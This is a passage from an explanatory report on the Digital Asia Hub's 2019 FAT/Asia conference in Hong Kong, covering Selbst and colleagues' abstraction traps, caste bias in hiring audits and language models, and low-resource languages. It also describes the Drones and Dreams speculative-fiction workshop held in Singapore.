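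Venkatasubramanian's paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), was more theoretical. Programmers learn abstraction, the habit of treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that this habit defeats attempts to make software fair, because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of a tool inside it. They described five resulting errors, which they called traps.

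The first, the framing trap, is to model too little of the system. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 black defendants and 60 of every 100 white defendants before trial. The judge follows every recommendation for the white defendants but overrules a quarter of its release recommendations for the black defendants. The court then releases 60 white defendants and only 45 black ones, even though the tool treated both groups equally.

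The portability trap is to assume that a tool that works in one place will be fair in another. Selbst and colleagues took an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how people in a village might share a generator or how they paid for electricity. In India, Sambasivan and colleagues reported that a face recognition service for police in eight states had retrained a Western system on photographs of film stars to reduce its bias. Indian film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the retraining introduced another bias.

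The other three traps are assuming that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness, overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, and assuming that the answer must be technological. For instance, a judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, and gradually come to care more about predicted danger than about rehabilitation.

Selbst and colleagues' remedy was for designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in what they model and test. They admitted that nobody can design for every circumstance. Designers still have to make a hard judgement about what to include, and they may leave out the people with the least influence. But the approach is a practical improvement on testing the software alone.

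### Caste as a data category

Caste shows why it matters which groups a designer chooses to compare. Castes are ranked hereditary groups, and India has more than 3,000 of them, including subcastes. For affirmative action, the government sorts them into a few legal categories, including the Scheduled Castes (mostly Dalits), the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes.

A common American test is the 80% rule, a guideline from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that computer scientists have turned into a formula. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination.

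Suppose a company in India uses software to shortlist 300 of 1,000 job applicants, and an auditor applies the rule to the usual American categories, race and gender. All the applicants are Indian, so the auditor would classify them all as Asian and have no second racial group to compare. The invented figures below show the results for gender, and also for caste, which this audit would not cover.

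| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate | Ratio to the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Other castes | 800 | 280 | 35% | 1.00 |
| Dalits | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.29 |

The software passes a fairness test for gender and can't fail one for race, yet a Dalit candidate is less than a third as likely as anyone else to be shortlisted.

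Removing surnames, which often reveal caste in India, would not solve this, because other details in an application can also indicate caste. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem*, from April 2026, describes two candidates. One went to a government-run school in a small town, has a father in a junior government job, took two years out after school and lists no corporate internships. The other went to a private school in South Delhi, has a father in "business" and spent a semester abroad. The first is more likely to belong to a category that qualifies for affirmative action. Software trained on a company's past hiring can learn to favor the second candidate's background without any information about caste.

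Auditors can't easily use the proxies that work in America either. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, skin tone is a weaker guide to caste than to race, and many Indian postcodes contain slums next to expensive houses.

The 80% rule can be calculated once someone supplies each applicant's caste, but it may still conflict with Indian ideas of justice. India's main remedy for caste discrimination is reservation, a system of constitutional quotas, and nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought it up as a way to make algorithms fair. If the company in the example gave Dalits 15% of the places on its shortlist, it would choose 45 of them, or 22.5% of those who applied. The rate for everyone else would be about 32%. The company would then meet a 15% quota but fail the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.71, and the calculation can't determine which standard is right.

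Noopur Raval, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, was to speak in Hong Kong on caste as a "social data category" and its implications for machine learning. The talk is not available, but her essay from later that year, *An Agenda for Decolonizing Data Science* (Raval, 2019), covers related ground. Raval described how British officials in India tried to make the colony predictable, and so easier to govern, by producing censuses and handbooks that classified people by caste, tribe and occupation, with sample photographs. She compared this with modern risk assessment because in both cases the people in charge of the database care less about describing a person fully than about estimating a threat.

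The auditor in the hiring example needs to know each applicant's caste, and a list of applicants by caste is the kind of record that worried Raval. She also thought it somewhat futile to demand that databases be accurate, because they exist to let someone look people up for temporary purposes, whether or not the record represents them faithfully.

That seems too pessimistic here. The categories in the table are crude, but a gap between 10% and 35% would be useful evidence for a Dalit applicant with a complaint. Leaving caste out of the records would protect the employer more than the applicant, since the software can learn to discriminate without it. An independent auditor could hold the caste data and never show it to the employer, although applicants would need some reason to trust the auditor.

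### Caste in language models

Researchers have since begun to test language models for caste bias. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the main characters' caste where relevant. Some prompts started afresh each time, while others included the model's earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers recorded the religion or caste in each story by hand and compared the totals with census figures.

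GPT-4 Turbo wrote about dominant castes and religions far more often than their share of the population would justify. Asking for a different story helped only sometimes. Seth and colleagues thought the model probably exaggerated the imbalance in its training data, a pattern they called winner-take-all. For example, if 60% of the wedding stories in a model's training data are about dominant castes, a model that always picks the most likely option will write about them nearly every time. Adding more varied data may then change little until stories about dominant castes are no longer the most common. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so this explanation is partly inference.

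GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may do better or worse. A model that writes too few stories about Dalit weddings also won't necessarily reject Dalit job applicants. But researchers now have much better tools for checking than in 2019. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) presents a test that covers 136 caste groups and six religions, and applies it to models such as DeepSeek V3. *IndiCASA* (2025) scores a model's bias from 0 to 100 using text the model writes freely, so researchers don't have to limit it to multiple-choice answers.

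### Languages with little data

Sneha Jha, who worked on clinical language at the speech-recognition company Nuance Communications, spoke about the performance gap in "low-resource" computational linguistics, meaning language technology for languages with little digital text or few labelled examples. Only the title of her talk survives. Her subject was whether the software works in these languages, while the participants in Seoul in 2017 had talked about language mainly as a question of who can read whose research.

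Software that learns from examples makes more mistakes when it has fewer examples, and the number available depends on who writes online and in which language. India has 30 languages with more than a million speakers each, but Sambasivan and colleagues noted that many AI systems there work in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a hospital program could misread a sentence about a patient's allergy. The Hub had heard at its first workshop that a lack of examples can also make hate speech harder to find in Myanmar.

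Language models have changed the problem since 2019. One large model can now learn many languages together, so a language with little text can benefit from what the model has learned from the others. But people still have to check the results, and *IndiCASA* points out that human annotation is especially hard to expand in languages with few resources. A model may therefore write fluently in a language before anyone has tested what it writes about caste.

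### A tool for finding gender bias

Nishtha Madaan of IBM Research and her co-authors built a tool to help writers notice gender stereotypes about jobs. An earlier version of their paper, *Generating Clues for Gender based Occupation De-biasing in Text* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2018), begins with a well-known failure of machine translation. When a program translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor" into Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and back into English, the nurse became a woman and the doctor a man.

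The user enters a story and chooses a country and a period. The program works out whom each pronoun refers to, looks for any of 996 occupations and infers people's gender from their names. It ignores jobs that its list marks as specific to one gender. For any other job, it searches DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, for real people of the opposite gender who did that work in the chosen country and period. If it finds any, it flags the sentence as possibly biased and shows these people to the user, who decides what to change.

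Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the tool with a story that starts "John is a doctor". For the United States between 1980 and 2000, the tool found female doctors, and the writer could change John to Mary. For the United States in the eighteenth century, it found none and labelled the story free of bias. It also found none for Russia between 1980 and 2000. Madaan and colleagues took these differences as a sign that the tool adapts to culture and time.

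The Russian result is wrong, because most doctors in the late Soviet Union were women. It reflects a gap in the tool's database. The printed sample query may be part of the cause, because it requires each person's date of death and so would miss anyone still alive. Selbst and colleagues would call this the portability trap, even though the makers designed the tool to take account of place.

Judging one sentence at a time is also a problem, because a single story about a male doctor is fine. A stereotype appears only when most stories make the doctor a man. Counting across thousands of stories, as Seth and colleagues did for caste, is a better way to find one. Madaan's tool is more useful as a prompt for writers to stop and think, leaving the decision to them.

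### The open problems session

In the last working session, the Hub wanted participants to write a paper together setting out concrete research problems and gaps in Asia. It had been impressed by a similar paper on machine-learning problems in East Africa. Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/ASIA*, the final agenda, gives this session and a parallel one on speculative fiction an hour and a half, with Jayaram and Venkatasubramanian leading the work on open problems, and allows half an hour for the groups to report back. The Hub's page on the finished conference links to the agenda and the speakers but mentions no such paper.

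The only outside account of the discussion appears to be Digital Watch's *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency (FAT)/Asia Conference*, which is three short paragraphs long. It reports that the main questions were about bias in AI and how to make AI transparent and accountable, and that participants also discussed geopolitics and the political economy of AI development. It highlights Marda's paper and her recommendations but does not report any replies to them.

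In June 2019 Marda, Angela Daly of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Li Hui of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science and five others published *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff et al., 2019), a report comparing national approaches to AI. Marda, Daly and Li had all spoken at the conference in January, but they and their co-authors thanked the participants of a different workshop, held at Daly's university that month, so the conference may have had little to do with the report.

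## Drones and Dreams: a weekend of writing fiction about AI

In December 2018, less than four weeks before the Hong Kong conference, the Hub gathered a group in Singapore to write a book of fiction about AI in two days. Jayaram invited Amy Johnson, who had helped lead the closing exercise in Tokyo, to design and run the workshop and edit the book. Johnson is a linguistic anthropologist who also publishes fiction. She was then a research fellow at Amherst College and studied digital play, the politics of language and governments' use of social media. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative supported both the workshop and the conference. The literary agency Jacaranda was a partner in the workshop.

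### The call and the weekend

The weekend followed the model of a book sprint, in which a group meets for a few days and leaves with a finished book. In its call for applications, *Apply Now* (2018), the Digital Asia Hub told people that they did not have to be writers or AI specialists, or to have joined a book sprint before. Johnson (2018) circulated Jayaram's own invitation to a mailing list of internet researchers in *Apply Now! Speculative Fiction & AI Futures*. In it, Jayaram wrote that applicants did not need to call themselves writers, academics or artists, "or indeed any other limiting frame or role", but did expect "awesomeness, spirit and imagination" from them.

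The timetable, however, was short. Johnson sent the message on 1 December with a broken link, then sent a working one. Applications closed at noon on 5 December, the Hub promised answers by the 8th, and the workshop began on the 15th. Successful applicants had about a week to find an affordable flight to Singapore or arrange childcare, so the schedule probably favoured people who lived nearby or had few commitments.

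The participants wrote alone and in groups from speculative prompts, short starting points for imagining a future. The exercise was a much longer version of the kind Watson and Maly had run with index cards in 2016. In her introduction to the resulting book, the Digital Asia Hub's *Drones and Dreams* (2019), Johnson wrote that the schedule was tight because the Hub wanted to launch the book at the January conference. She also thought short deadlines help people who do not normally write, because they have to commit to an idea before they can start doubting it.

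The Hub arranged design and production before the writing began, and published the 210-page book as a free download in January. By then it had been promising a white paper on the AI in Asia series for two years. Unlike a collection of stories, which writers can finish without agreeing on anything, a white paper needs conclusions that an organisation can endorse.

### Why the organisers chose fiction

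Jayaram had given one reason at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva a year earlier, when she complained about old science-fiction dystopias. According to the rough transcript, she said they made little sense in much of Asia, where they were a step removed from local popular culture. She added that a lot of Western culture comes from Japanese anime and other people's ideas about robots. That makes it harder to say which dystopias are Western, but it supports her complaint that people in the AI debate were drawing on a narrow set of stories.

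Johnson argued similarly in her introduction that utopias, dystopias, moral panics and stories of progress dominate talk about AI, particularly from Western perspectives. She wanted the book to concentrate on Asian perspectives and on lived experience, relationships and community. She defined the Asian connection broadly, to include people who had worked or studied in the region or were interested in it. A few participants came from elsewhere.

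The organisers' other reason was to let more people take part. In its call, the Digital Asia Hub pointed out that AI would significantly affect people who had no part in creating it, and in some cases already did. Johnson thought speculative writing would let these people join in, since nobody needs expertise to imagine a future. This partly answers a question Jayaram had left open in Geneva, which was how anyone would find out what the people affected by AI want. Someone who could not comment usefully on a draft law about automated welfare decisions might still write a good scene about waiting for a decision. But nobody in government has to read the scene, and the people with most at stake were unlikely to be able to spend a weekend writing in Singapore.

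Others in Singapore were interested in stories about AI that year. In September, Nanyang Technological University's *AI Narratives in Singapore* (2018) advertised a workshop with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. The organisers' premise was that the cultural meanings people attach to AI significantly influence how it develops, how governments regulate it and what the public thinks of it, which would make it important whose stories circulate.

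*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay in a journal of science-fiction research, disputes the hopeful view that such fiction brings more kinds of people into debates about AI and may even steer the technology. It complains that science fiction about AI generally gives little prominence to the most striking facts about the technology. This is a particular risk for a workshop open to people with no technical knowledge, who may write about robots they remember from films. The Hub could reply that an engineer who knows exactly how a system works may still have no idea what it is like to be turned down by one.

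### What the writers imagined

Big Sky Library's catalogue entry for *Drones & Dreams* lists fifteen stories, a poem and a comic by seventeen writers and artists. Jayaram wrote the foreword. The organisers printed prompts and shorter responses to them in a section called "Seeds and Fragments", which follows the finished pieces. The themes listed in Author Wars' *Drones & Dreams* include "Cities and Infrastructure" and "Piracy, Credit and Emergency".

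One short piece in *Drones & Dreams*, probably from that part of the book, is a monologue of about two hundred words by Patricia de Vries. The speaker, Bennie, catches stray nanobots for a living. The service gets about 500 calls a day and is short-staffed. In typhoon season the bots creep into people's homes to keep dry, and one recently screamed at customers in a restaurant and threw hot dumplings, frightening an old lady so badly that she ended up in hospital. Recruits have to be as fit as commandos, able to read and write code, and no taller than five feet. They can't have a partner or a family because the work is so dangerous. Bennie says the best ones are suicidal and want to serve the public, and cheerfully adds that the pay is good.

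Bennie never mentions who made the bots, who let them loose or whether anyone has tried to hold those people accountable. K.S. Park considers programmers responsible for such machines, but that doesn't help the old lady much if nobody can tell whose bot it was. The city in the sketch has responded by hiring people to clean up, and the conditions of the job select for people nobody would miss. De Vries depicts fairly precisely what Jayaram had warned against in Geneva, with marginalised people bearing the burden of adapting.

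The sketch also reverses the Tokyo participant's idea of robots as a substitute for immigrants. In de Vries's city the robots have created a labour shortage, and the service advertises worldwide for workers. De Vries does not explain how the bots became strays or what rule might have prevented it. She is better at showing who bears the burden, which official plans for automation can easily leave out.

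In her introduction to the collection, Johnson described other pieces in a phrase or so each. Several of the ideas touch on subjects from the Hub's earlier meetings:

- "Pre-citizens" are stuck in limbo while they try to become citizens of any country that will have them. For the Indians Vidushi Marda described in Geneva, being counted brought a claim on the state. A pre-citizen sounds like someone whom officials have counted without granting the claim.
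- Self-driving cars work on Vedic principles, meaning those of the oldest Hindu scriptures. As with Matthieu Cherubini's imaginary cars at the first workshop, the pedestrian who steps into the road has not chosen the principles.
- Smart cities run on scores from Dance Dance Revolution, an arcade game in which players step on arrows in time to music. This sounds absurd, but it is not obvious that dancing is a worse test than the number of phone contacts, which real lending apps in India have used.
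- Adults struggling with grief receive software on prescription. If a doctor or an official prescribes the software, it matters whether the mourner can refuse it and who sees what they tell it.

Johnson also mentioned old bureaucratic struggles that reappear in new technocratic systems, and families who live across several languages. These subjects are much closer than a robot uprising to what people at the Hub's workshops had described. Jac sm Kee's example of Malaysian identity cards, for instance, was a story about bureaucracy that involved no invented technology.

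### What the stories are evidence of

The book is weak evidence of what people in Asia think about AI, because the organisers guided what the writers wrote about. The Hub had told applicants in advance that the project would focus less on "spectacles of utopia or dystopia", so the shortage of killer robots in Johnson's summary tells us little about whether people in Asia are less afraid of AI. If several pieces deal with cities, that may be because the organisers handed out prompts about cities. Readers can compare the printed prompts with the responses to see which ideas the writers added themselves.

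The contributors were also a small and unusual group. They had heard about the workshop through the Hub's networks, applied within a few days and contributed to a book in English. Finding out what Indonesians or Koreans think about AI would require asking a representative sample the same questions. Readers also can't assume that the writers share their characters' opinions; De Vries, for example, presumably does not think that suicidal people make the best public servants.

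Stories are no better as forecasts. A writer adds details to make a future convincing, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely to happen. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a city will have a serious problem with stray robots, and a one in ten chance that a city with that problem would refuse to hire catchers with families. The chance of both is one in a hundred, even though the version with the hiring rule is easier to picture.

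The pieces can show what worried these particular writers and what they took for granted, and can help a reader notice a question early. *Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) defends a related method, collaborative design fiction, in which people create stories together about imagined technology. It argues that scholars can learn about the emerging effects of AI from cases where difficulties in developing it reveal wider social possibilities. Bennie's job fits this quite well. The bots have failed, and the failure suggests that a city with many autonomous machines may need a public service for abandoned ones, with decent working conditions and a way to bill the owners. A city official could consider that idea without believing anything else in the sketch.

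Johnson claimed that speculative techniques are a simple way to let more people take part in imagining the future. The workshop is reasonable evidence for that, since it required no experience of fiction or AI and its participants helped to fill a book in a weekend. The organisers did not present the book as a survey or a forecast, and nobody seems to have tested whether involving more people in this way improves anyone's decisions about AI.

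### The launch and later projects

The book came out on the evening of 12 January 2019, at the end of the conference. The Digital Asia Hub's agenda (2018) scheduled Johnson to lead a session on speculative fiction that afternoon, after which participants would move to Mettā, a members' club for entrepreneurs in the Lan Kwai Fong nightlife district, for a public panel, the launch and a reception. A members' club was a slightly odd place to launch a book meant to widen the conversation, although anyone could register while seats lasted.

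The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's notice of the conference, *Fairness, Verantwortlichkeit und Transparenz beim maschinellen Lernen*, gives the panel's full title as "AI Futures: A panel on AI, Ethics and Imagination". The Digital Asia Hub wrote afterwards, in *Launch event* (2019), that global experts had come "to riff on all things AI, ethics and culture". No account of what they said appears to survive.

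Johnson wanted readers to continue what the workshop had started. The participants' last task in Singapore was to write new prompts, which she printed near the end of the book, and she asked readers who tried any of the prompts to write to her. *Drones & Dreams*, the announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes the final output as new pieces of fiction and doesn't mention the prompts. They may be the most reusable part of the book, because a teacher or a campaign group can work with a prompt in an afternoon without knowing anything about the workshop.

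The Institute of Network Cultures, a research centre in Amsterdam, later put de Vries's sketch on its website. The workshop's clearest successor was the Berkman Klein Center's 2022 research sprint on digital identity in times of crisis. It produced *Stories from (Un)Identified Worlds*, eight short stories, each with an interview with its author. The project's website also has a biography of Amy Johnson that mentions *Drones & Dreams* and says she regularly leads projects of this kind, so she was probably involved.

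In *Speculative Fiction*, the Berkman Klein Center explained that such stories bring a large subject like digital identification down to a scale that individuals and communities can imagine and act on. It particularly favoured hopepunk, fiction in which people keep trying to improve their society without expecting ever to finish. The interviews were a sensible addition because an interviewer can ask whether the author is worried about a technology, hopes for it or just thought it would be funny, while a reader with only the story has to guess.
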